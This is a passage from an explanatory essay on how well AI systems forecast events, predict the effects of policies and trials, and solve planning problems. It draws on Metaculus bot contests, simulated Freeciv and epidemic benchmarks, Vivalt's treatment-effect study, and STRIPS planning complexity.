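Metaculus then compared a team of ten bots with the team of ten professionals, mostly by taking each team's median. To avoid favouring bots that had been lucky against the professionals, it picked the bot team on the questions that the professionals did not answer. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

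If the bots said 60% and the professionals said 70%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.70), or about −15. A score of zero is a tie. Ben Wilson of Metaculus published the results to date in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026):

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
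| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is like giving 57% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 70%, and a score of −0.26 is like giving it 69.8%. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time.

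About a hundred questions are too few to show which team is slightly better. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened, that range is equivalent to the bots giving it between about 67% and 72%. The change from spring to summer is also well within chance, so the last two rows don't establish a trend that will soon put the bots above zero.

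The professionals still look better when forecasters are ranked individually. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. This ranking probably overstates their advantage, because each professional could learn from nine colleagues while forecasting and no bot could. Luck also affects this ranking more than it affects the comparison of teams.

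The near-tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. How a bot is built matters more than it used to. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that Metaculus made by giving OpenAI's o3 model a single standard prompt came second of 96. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th of 173, behind bots that ran several searches and combined several models. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots.

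### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have risen quickly in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone and held each season on about fifty or sixty questions. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a press report that the best bot came 25th in one Cup and that a bot from the company Mantic came eighth of 549 in the next, in summer 2025. No bot had reached the top ten before. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

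*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that, as of 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Cup, including first. Those standings were interim, and de Neufville works with Preseen. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

These ranks are weaker evidence than the FutureEval scores. Most entrants are amateurs, many answer only a few of the questions, and with so few questions a high place takes luck. A rank also depends heavily on which opponents are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

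### Which objections survive?

FutureEval avoids the problem of a frozen human baseline, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots within the same few days. The professionals could also confer, which largely answers the complaint about forecasters working alone. In July, Good Judgment welcomed Metaculus' fresh human benchmarks and noted that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", though it warned that short-term questions limit what such contests can show. Metaculus had not yet published the spring results then, and in those and the summer results the professionals' lead has almost disappeared.

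Copying from human forecasts is harder to rule out completely, because a bot that searches the web can find a betting market where one exists. But the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, and few people bet on the sort of question Metaculus asked, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a given month.

Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is still valid. FutureEval covers elections, geopolitics, health, law, sport and share prices, but its spring questions all had answers by the end of May, and government and military decision-makers did not choose them. Neither organization has shown that AI matches the best human forecasters on questions about events several years ahead for which there is little data, and testing this would take several years.

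### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams using simple automated tools, at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)".

The prediction has held so far. Matching a team of trained people would not refute it, and no test described here shows AI meaningfully ahead of one. The ForecastBench and FutureEval scores also cover a mix of questions, only some of which are about geopolitics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events have refuted the prediction or soon will, but it is premature to say that they already have.

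But the prediction looked much more likely to hold when it was made. Bots were then losing to professionals by about 18 points a question, and a year later the difference was too small to detect. AI scores should level off a little above human ones if people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, and keep rising if they are not. The two close seasons in 2026 are consistent with either outcome, and one more year of FutureEval should show which is happening.

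The condition about tools will make the prediction harder to test. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A tie between bots and professionals may therefore be a tie between AI and people using AI, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about. It would also mean that unaided people have already fallen behind.

### The forecasts that nearly everyone got wrong

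People and AI systems have both done badly at forecasting AI itself. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved such a problem the month before.

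A few months earlier, in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If the event happens, a 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

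When forecasts of AI progress miss, they are nearly always too low. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

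Superforecasters and experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. AI systems had matched that score by July 2026.

Some forecasts, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable trends was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and national income by now.

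Todd says he made errors because AI began to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the new trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. This habit is sensible for most subjects, since the world usually changes slowly, and Metaculus tells its simple bots to put extra weight on the status quo. The habit fails when the pace of change itself changes, which is often when a government most needs a forecast.

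Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who foresaw AI's progress succeeded by taking straight-line trends in capability seriously, and that their forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Forecasting skill seems to depend partly on the subject, so a record on elections and share prices is limited evidence of skill on a subject where old patterns no longer hold.

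### What a good forecast is worth to a planner

Plans depend on many small facts about the near future, such as whether a builder will stay solvent or a neighbouring state will hold its election on time. AI can now forecast such things much faster than people can, and on more questions than any human team could cover. De Neufville says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board for one Cup question. An official at the research organization RAND, quoted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, said that human forecasters would need months to make even a first forecast on all the questions his organization follows. A planner may gain more from a thousand adequate forecasts than from ten slightly better ones.

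Choosing a policy takes more than forecasting events, because the planner has to know what would happen under each option. An event forecast includes the forecaster's guess about which option the authority will take. Suppose two advisers each give a 70% chance that a city's road deaths will fall next year. The first is 90% sure the council will lower speed limits. She thinks deaths have a 75% chance of falling if it does and a 25% chance if it doesn't, which gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The second thinks speed limits make no difference and the chance is 70% either way.

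The council's decision matters a great deal if the first adviser is right, but hardly at all if the second is. Yet they gave the same forecast, so they will get the same Brier score whatever happens.

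## Can AI predict what a policy will do?

The two advisers make different causal forecasts, which are predictions of how an outcome would change if someone intervened and all else stayed the same. When the intervention is a policy, this change is called the policy's treatment effect. The first adviser puts it at 50 percentage points and the second at zero. AI systems that match the best human forecasters at predicting events may still be poor at predicting treatment effects.

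### A recession after an election

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead anyone who uses it to make a decision. It gives the probability that one thing happens in the cases where another does, such as the chance of a recession next year if the challenger wins this year's election. Forecasting sites can ask for such forecasts and score them whenever the condition comes true.

Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak economy leads more people to vote for the challenger and makes a recession more likely, but who wins doesn't affect whether a recession happens.

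| Economy before the election | Chance that the challenger wins | Chance of a recession, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% |

Of the challenger's wins, 80% happen in weak economies. The chance of a recession after such a win is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. After a win for the incumbent, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Both forecasts are correct, but the challenger causes none of the 30-point gap between them. If a coin toss decided the election, the chance of a recession would be 35% under either winner.

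Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a short paper from June, write the conditional forecast as P(Y | X) and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. If z stands for the possible states of every common cause, here the economy, the two are:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Only the last factor differs. Learning that the challenger won is evidence about the economy, whereas installing the challenger by coin toss is not.

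The formulas also show when a conditional forecast is safe to use. If everyone can see before the election that the economy is weak, both conditional forecasts are 60% and the misleading gap disappears. Conditional forecasts can mislead when there are common causes that the forecaster can't see. A central bank may cut interest rates because its private data show trouble ahead, so rate cuts will seem to cause recessions. Councils may lower speed limits after an unusually deadly year, but the next year would probably have been less deadly anyway.

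A city can observe the results of only the policy it chooses. Researchers have therefore tested AI where they can observe the results of more than one option, in simulations that they can rewind and run again and in trials that compare similar groups of people.

### Replaying a simulated world

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) released a much larger study, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran simulated worlds to a chosen moment, saved them and wrote a report on the state of each. They then restarted each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a war broke out in 700 of the replays, its true probability was about 70%. AI models read the reports and forecast what would happen. For most yes-or-no questions, a model's score was the squared difference between its forecast and the true probability.

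Real events give cruder feedback than replays. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance gets the same Brier score whether its true chance was 70% or 95%. With replays, researchers can score the forecast against the true chance, so the penalty is zero if that chance was 70% and (0.70 − 0.95)², or about 0.06, if it was 95%. They can also restart the same world with and without a policy to measure the policy's actual effect.

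The team tested 24 models of varying ability. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines the results of many benchmarks.

The models did badly in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations build cities, research technologies and fight wars. They had to predict, for example, whether one civilization would capture a city from another by turn 90. On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate. The best model's average score was 0.103 and the base rate's was 0.074, which correspond to typical errors of about 32 and 27 percentage points. Every model would also have done better by answering 50% each time, though the team had chosen questions with evenly spread probabilities, which favours that answer.

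This base rate came from replays of the other seven games in the test, which the models never saw, so it resembles the judgement of an official who has watched similar events unfold in seven other countries. Nine of the 24 models did beat it on events with a true chance of 5% or less, but these models gave the lowest probabilities overall, which made them less accurate on the other questions. In a city simulator based on SimCity, 17 models beat the base rate on questions with middling probabilities, so the Freeciv result doesn't hold for simulated worlds in general.

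Lee and colleagues also used Freeciv to test conditional forecasts. They gave the models one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization would lose three cities, and asked the same question again. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction. But the average forecast moved by 17 percentage points, while the true probability moved by only 7. Overall, the forecasts were no better with the fact than without it.

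### Vaccinating a simulated town

The third simulator was closest to policy. It simulated an epidemic in a town of 5,000 people, in four versions that differed in how easily the disease spread. The models received a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. Some questions added a vaccination campaign on day 21 that would reach 25%, 50% or 90% of the population.

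More capable models predicted the number of infections under vaccination more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean that the capability and accuracy rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated). All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 of them adjusted for it well enough to do better than if they had repeated their own forecasts for an unvaccinated town.

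However, the score doesn't isolate that skill, because it is based on forecasts of infections after vaccination rather than of the infections the vaccine prevents. A model that was unusually good at forecasting the epidemic would score well even if it was only ordinary at estimating the vaccine's effect.

On the forecasts without vaccination, only seven of the 24 models beat a textbook epidemic equation. The equation tracks S, the number of people who have not yet caught the disease, and I, the number who are infectious:

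dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/10

N is the population, and β is the number of contacts a person has each day multiplied by the chance that each contact passes on the disease. I is divided by 10 because people are infectious for ten days on average. In the version where the disease spread most slowly, β was 6 × 0.03 = 0.18. On day 20, 327 people were infectious and 4,569 had not yet caught the disease. The equation predicts about 54 new infections in the next day (0.18 × 4,569 × 327 / 5,000) and about 33 recoveries, so the epidemic is still growing. Repeating the calculation up to day 60 gives the forecast.

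The report on the town contained every number this calculation needs. The equation still beat most of the models, even though it gave a single figure with no allowance for chance and the scoring rewarded a well-judged range.

A planner would probably get better results from the same models, because the team requested the lowest available reasoning setting for each, and a model that could write and run code could solve the equation directly. Low reasoning effort seems to explain less of the failure in Freeciv. When the team let seven models reason more on 200 of the Freeciv questions, five improved, but all seven still scored worse than a constant answer of 50%.

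It is also unclear how well people would do. In the June paper, Lee and colleagues asked ten people 24 questions about Freeciv, and their average forecast was about as good as giving every possible answer equal probability. The group was too small to set a human standard.

### Right direction, wrong size

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions more directly, also using Freeciv. The researchers saved a game and continued it in several copies. They left one copy unchanged and made a real change in another, such as adding to a civilization's treasury or altering its attitude to a rival. A further copy received a placebo, a change too small or irrelevant to matter. Eleven models forecast the results with and without each change, so the researchers could compare the predicted effect with the actual one.

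Their measure of how well a model sizes effects is:

1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the actual effects)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a gift of gold leads a civilization to found two extra cities and a model predicts five, the model scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which is worse than if it had predicted no effect.

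Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 for predicting the size of effects, so a planner would have done better assuming the changes did nothing. The models also adjusted their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes. The researchers let the models reason in this test, so the low reasoning settings in the other Freeciv tests can't fully explain the poor results.

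Some of this overreaction looks correctable. When Li and colleagues gave one of the stronger models a set of tools and a manual on the game's rules and regularities, it scored 0.13. The game is partly random, so even a forecaster with full knowledge of its state could score only about 0.39. A finance ministry would give its AI system a comparable manual and tools.

A planner who can trust only the predicted direction of an effect can rule out harmful policies but can't rank the helpful ones. For example, the planner would know that both of the city's road-safety measures would reduce deaths, but not which would prevent more.

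### When fast growth may break off

Greater capability does not always improve forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, found that more capable models made worse long-horizon forecasts when a quantity's growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop.

Their historical data covered several kinds of crisis:

| Data | Furthest horizon or range | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
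|---|---|---|
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The measles data are the most convincing. The researchers chose the housing and hyperinflation cases because they already knew that the growth had stopped, so those cases can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. For measles, they used all 35 usable seasons from before the vaccine, whether or not the outbreak was severe. The correlation at two weeks was +0.64, meaning the more capable models did better at first, but they fell behind as the forecast horizon lengthened.

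To find the cause, the researchers generated two sets of synthetic data. One followed epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The other grew linearly and then fell in a similar way. More capable models did worse on the epidemics (correlation −0.62) and better on the linear data (+0.61), so a sudden fall alone was not enough to cause the problem. On the epidemics, the more capable models had followed the accelerating trend more closely and raised the top of their forecast range to match.

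The scoring rule matters here because a forecast range can miss by any amount. Suppose two models each estimate a number that weekly cases of a disease have a 90% chance of staying below. One estimates 2,000 and the other 100,000. When the outcome is below the estimate, the usual penalty is a tenth of the gap, so if 1,000 cases occur, the penalties are 100 and 9,900. If the question had been only whether cases would exceed 500, both models might have given the same probability and received the same score. On yes-or-no questions about Freeciv, more capable models did better in the May study too.

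A lack of historical knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. When the researchers named the country and start date for COVID-19 data, more capable models went from doing worse than less capable ones to doing better. Naming the source of the hyperinflation data made no difference, although the models had recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

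This failure is a problem for policy planners. Governments often act because something is growing dangerously fast, and their action may break the trend. A forecast that extends the trend in effect leaves out what the policy might change.

### Did the problem go away by November?

In the November study, Lee and colleagues asked models for numerical forecasts in Freeciv. More capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. In May, Merrill and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.42 in the same game at their longest horizon.

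The May study compared each forecast with a single continuation of the game, while the November study used 1,000 replays, so luck affected the May scores more. The May forecasts ran to turn 270 and the November forecasts stopped at turn 210, so growth had less time to break off in November. In May, the reversal was strongest for the size of a civilization's treasury, which usually rose and then fell sharply. None of the numerical questions in November were about treasuries. The November models were also generally newer. Any of these differences could have changed the sign, and the published results don't separate their effects.

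The measles results are also puzzling. According to the May study, more capable models set the top of their range too high, but the November study, using the same 1,339 state seasons, found that models in general set it too low. For each season, the models gave a level that cases at 20 weeks had a 75% chance of not exceeding. Cases exceeded that level in 82% of seasons, when they should have exceeded it in at most 25%.

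Both findings could be true. If a model forecasts slightly too few cases in nine seasons and far too many in the tenth, its forecasts are usually too low, but the tenth season largely determines its average error. A health department that used such forecasts would have too few beds in most years and occasionally far more than it needed.

Together, the two studies give reason not to assume that a more capable system forecasts better on every kind of problem. They are only weak evidence that the reversal is permanent, because it disappeared within six months in the one simulated world that both studies used.

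### Forecasting real trials

The results are better for real programmes, which matter more than strategy games. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, had AI models forecast treatment effects from the plans that economists file in public registries before running their studies. The models had no internet access, and she chose studies whose results first became public in 2026, after the training data ended for the models in each test.

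AI models also did much of the preparation. They drew 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers without seeing the results, but most had no clear counterpart in the finished papers. After checks on whether each question and result matched, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials.

Vivalt compared effects on wages, test scores and purchases by expressing them in standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome varies from person to person. When half of people experience a yes-or-no outcome, its standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

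OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for an outcome that half of people experience. This median covers only 862 of the 1,459 questions, which came from 21 papers published after the model's training data ended. The average error was larger, at 0.098 standard deviations, because some of the model's predictions were far off.

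| Forecast for the 862 questions | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | not reported | not reported | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was roughly half that of always predicting no effect, a rule that is hard to beat because so many social programmes fail in trials. Part of the remaining error came from the trials themselves, which measure effects imprecisely. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate this imprecision, it accounted for nearly 40% of the model's squared error.

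The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results, and wider ranges went with larger errors. A government could use these ranges to decide what to test. For example, a trial of a tutoring scheme adds little if the range is narrow and entirely above the level at which the scheme pays for itself, but there is good reason to run one if the range is wide and includes that level.

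The point forecasts are most useful for choosing between programmes when the predicted effects differ by much more than the model's typical error, which is about 0.05. If the model predicts effects of 0.30 and 0.05 for two programmes, the planner can be fairly confident about which is better. If it predicts 0.10 and 0.05, the ranking could easily be wrong.

Vivalt compared the models with these simple rules, not with people answering the same questions, so the study shows that AI can predict treatment effects but not that it does so better than economists. It also gives only modest evidence that more capable models predict better. On the 862 newest questions, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 0.0213, compared with 0.0226 for Claude Opus 4.6, a considerably older model.

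A model might have seen some results before its training ended, perhaps in a conference talk. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded papers that had any. She also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that each model had predicted best, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A more serious limit is that the 862 questions come from only 21 papers. Misjudging one programme can make dozens of forecasts wrong, so the questions amount to far fewer than 862 independent tests. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, which ministers' ideas for new programmes rarely have.

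### Simulated respondents

Another method is to have the model play the participants. Vivalt cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such an experiment, some people might read a message about a policy before giving their opinion of it, while others read nothing. The researchers had GPT-4 play many different Americans, with and without the message, and used the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect.

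The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including in studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies that each tested many interventions, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. These are more direct comparisons with humans than Vivalt's.

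However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. A campaign choosing one message to send would pick the right one, but a government deciding whether any of them is worth the cost would expect three times the real benefit. If the exaggeration is consistent, planners can measure it on past experiments and scale new predictions down. GPT-6 Astra needed less correction in Vivalt's study, where real effects rose by about 0.86 units for each one-unit increase in the predicted effect.

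Critics of simulated respondents object that a simulation can give lifelike answers and still get treatment effects wrong. Suppose support for a road toll is 50% among real people and 52% among those who have read a message about cleaner air. A simulation that gives 50% and 58% is off by at most six points, and its individual answers may be indistinguishable from real ones, but it puts the message's effect at eight points instead of two. Another simulation that gives 40% and 42% underestimates support by ten points in both groups but gets the effect exactly right.

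Realism also isn't enough for a deeper reason, which is the same one that made the election forecast misleading. Random assignment ensures that people who see a high price are similar, on average, to people who see a low one. A model prompted with an expensive bus ticket may instead simulate a richer city with richer passengers. The passengers being compared then differ in income as well as in the price they face, so the comparison gives something closer to P(Y | X) than to P(Y | do(X)).

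This objection can be answered by checking predicted effects against real experiments, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did. Their results show that simulated respondents can be useful for US survey experiments, in which participants usually read something and answer questions minutes later. Accurate predictions of survey answers are only weak evidence that simulations can predict whether a person would take a job, keep it for a year and move house to be near it.

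### From a trial to a national policy

Even a perfect forecast of a trial would not be enough to predict what a national policy would do, because conditions differ between places, a large programme may differ from a small one in more than size, and prices and behaviour can shift when everyone takes part.

Place matters in the epidemic simulator. The table gives the median number of new infections between day 20 and day 60 in Lee and colleagues' replays, for two versions of the town of 5,000.

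| Share of people vaccinated on day 21 | Slow-spreading disease | Fast-spreading disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,824 | 866 |
| 25% | 1,383 | 656 |
| 50% | 494 | 450 |
| 90% | 55 | 139 |

Vaccinating half the town with the same vaccine cuts new infections by 83% where the disease spreads slowly but by only 48% where it spreads fast. The difference arises because four in five people in the fast-spreading version had already caught the disease by day 20, so most doses came too late. A planner who used the result from one version to predict the other would be badly wrong unless they also knew how far the epidemic had gone.

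Social programmes vary in the same way, and usually nobody has an equation for the difference. For an earlier paper, Vivalt gathered 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers. Predicting each study's result from other studies of the same kind of programme and outcome gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations and an average error of 0.170. An AI system that reads about local conditions might predict results more accurately than averages of other studies do. GPT-6 Astra's smaller errors are consistent with that, though they come from a different set of studies.

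A policy can work better or worse at scale than it did in its trial. In the slow-spreading version, vaccinating 25% of the town halves new infections, because vaccinated people also stop infecting their neighbours. A trial that compared vaccinated people with their neighbours would miss the neighbours' benefit. A programme can do worse at scale when it depends on something scarce. A trial of tutoring can hire the 20 best tutors in a city, but a national programme may need 20,000, and many of them would probably be less skilled.

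The hardest effects to predict are those that appear only when everyone takes part. Suppose a town has 200 vacancies and 1,000 people looking for work, and a trial coaches 50 of them for interviews. Of those coached, 30% find a job, compared with about 20% of the rest. If coaching only helps people get ahead of others in the queue, coaching all 1,000 would fill the same 200 vacancies and employment would not rise. In that case, an AI system that correctly predicted the trial's ten-point gain would still mislead a government deciding whether to coach everyone.

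Price changes can undo a policy in a similar way. A trial that gives 100 families a rent subsidy of $200 a month won't affect rents in a large city. But if every tenant gets the subsidy and landlords raise rents by $150, each family gains only $50. If half the tenants get it and rents rise by $75, the other half end up $75 a month worse off, which the trial would not have shown. People may also change their behaviour because they know the rule the government is following.

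A capable AI system could reason about all of these effects. It could combine a trial with local records and a model of the housing market, and it might do so better than a ministry's economists. But there are few results to score such forecasts against, because governments seldom introduce a national policy in a way that allows a fair comparison. Vivalt's collection includes two studies that come close, one of school phone bans and one of limits on buying sugary drinks with American food assistance. Both compare the change in outcomes in places that adopted the rule with the change in places that didn't. These two studies and one other paper from the same registry supplied only 53 of the 1,459 questions.

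## Can AI find good plans and carry them out?

Besides predicting what policies would do, a planner has to think of good options and carry out the one it chooses. Computer scientists have worked on planning since the 1950s. Their systems now handle longer plans and messier settings, although most of the evidence comes from puzzles, games and simulated businesses.

### Means-ends analysis

Herbert Simon, who had described how administrators satisfice, also helped to write one of the first planning programs. *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) describes this program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which used means-ends analysis. GPS compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduced differences of that kind. If it couldn't take the action yet, it made whatever the action required a new goal and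 repeated the process.

Allen Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the new goal.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a summary on an educational website, shows a trace of the program working on a small logic problem. The program starts with "R and (if not P, then Q)" and must turn it into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed list of rewriting rules.

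1. The two halves are in the wrong order. One rule allows the program to swap them, which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left half now has an "if" where the goal has an "or". The program considers a rule that would need the left half to have a different form first. Changing the form is no easier than the original problem, so the program rejects this subgoal.
3. Another rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
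4. Only the order inside the brackets is still wrong. The program swaps P and Q, finds that the result matches the goal, and stops.

GPS relied on its programmers for a table showing which actions reduce which differences, and nobody has such a table for homelessness. The method also works badly when achieving one subgoal undoes another. Suppose a planner has to build a tower with block A on B and B on C, and C starts on top of A. If it begins with "A on B", it moves C aside, puts A on B, and then has to take A off again to get B onto C. A ministry makes a similar mistake if it cuts taxes to win support for a reform and then can't afford the reform.

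### Why no planner can be perfect

Many later planning programs describe problems in a notation called STRIPS, named after a program for controlling a robot. A STRIPS problem has a list of conditions that are true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, "start rebuilding the junction" might require that the council has approved the money and bought the land, and it might close the road.

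A planning problem with 30 true-or-false conditions can have about a billion states, and even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 30 discs from one peg to another takes about a billion moves, or 34 years at one move a second.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Like most computer scientists, Bylander assumed that no fast method exists for such problems.

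The proof that modest memory is enough also shows why the search can take so long. To check whether one state can lead to another within a billion steps, the computer tries every possible state as the halfway point. For each, it checks whether a plan of half that length leads there from the start, and whether another leads from there to the goal. With 30 conditions, about 30 halvings reduce the question to single steps. The computer has to remember only about one halfway state per halving, about 900 bits in all, but it may have to try a billion halfway points at each halving.

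Simplifying the actions helps surprisingly little. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Bylander found some easy cases, but he remarked that means-ends analysis seemed to solve only one of them easily, the case where actions have no preconditions. GPS would never have to turn a precondition into a new goal in that case. All of these results assume that the planner knows the starting state exactly and that actions never fail, which no government can assume.

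So no planner, however intelligent, can be sure of finding a plan whenever one exists. Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligence would outperform humans, and the theorem is consistent with that, because people face the same hard problems with less time and memory. Chess on boards of unlimited size is at least as hard as STRIPS planning, but computers beat every grandmaster on the standard board.

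The theorem is also about the worst cases, and many problems have a structure that makes an acceptable plan easy to find. For example, a planner can rearrange any number of blocks by putting them all on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, so here too even a superintelligence would often have to settle for an acceptable one.

### Language models against classical planners

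Language models used to fail at even simple planning puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) showed in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this was no longer true. They wrote 360 new tasks, based on eight kinds used in an international planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks without any tools, while the best classical planner, a program written specifically for planning, solved 234. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, solved none.

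The totals hide large differences between kinds of task:

| Kind of task (45 of each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best of three classical planners |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening nuts with spanners | 45 | 38 |
| Making sandwiches for children | 44 | 31 |
| Stacking blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Painting floor tiles | 25 | 21 |
| Delivering packages | 30 | 33 |
| Running lifts | 36 | 45 |
| Pushing boxes in a warehouse | 15 | 22 |
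| Directing planetary rovers | 16 | 34 |

Someone who used the best classical planner for each kind of task would solve 253, slightly more than the model. The classical planners also run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the models need large clusters of chips. An agent that can run code can use both by calling a classical planner when its own attempt fails.

To test whether the model was relying on familiar words such as "truck" and "deliver", Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight puzzles anyway. On the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, out of 141, so memory of particular puzzles can't explain most of its success.

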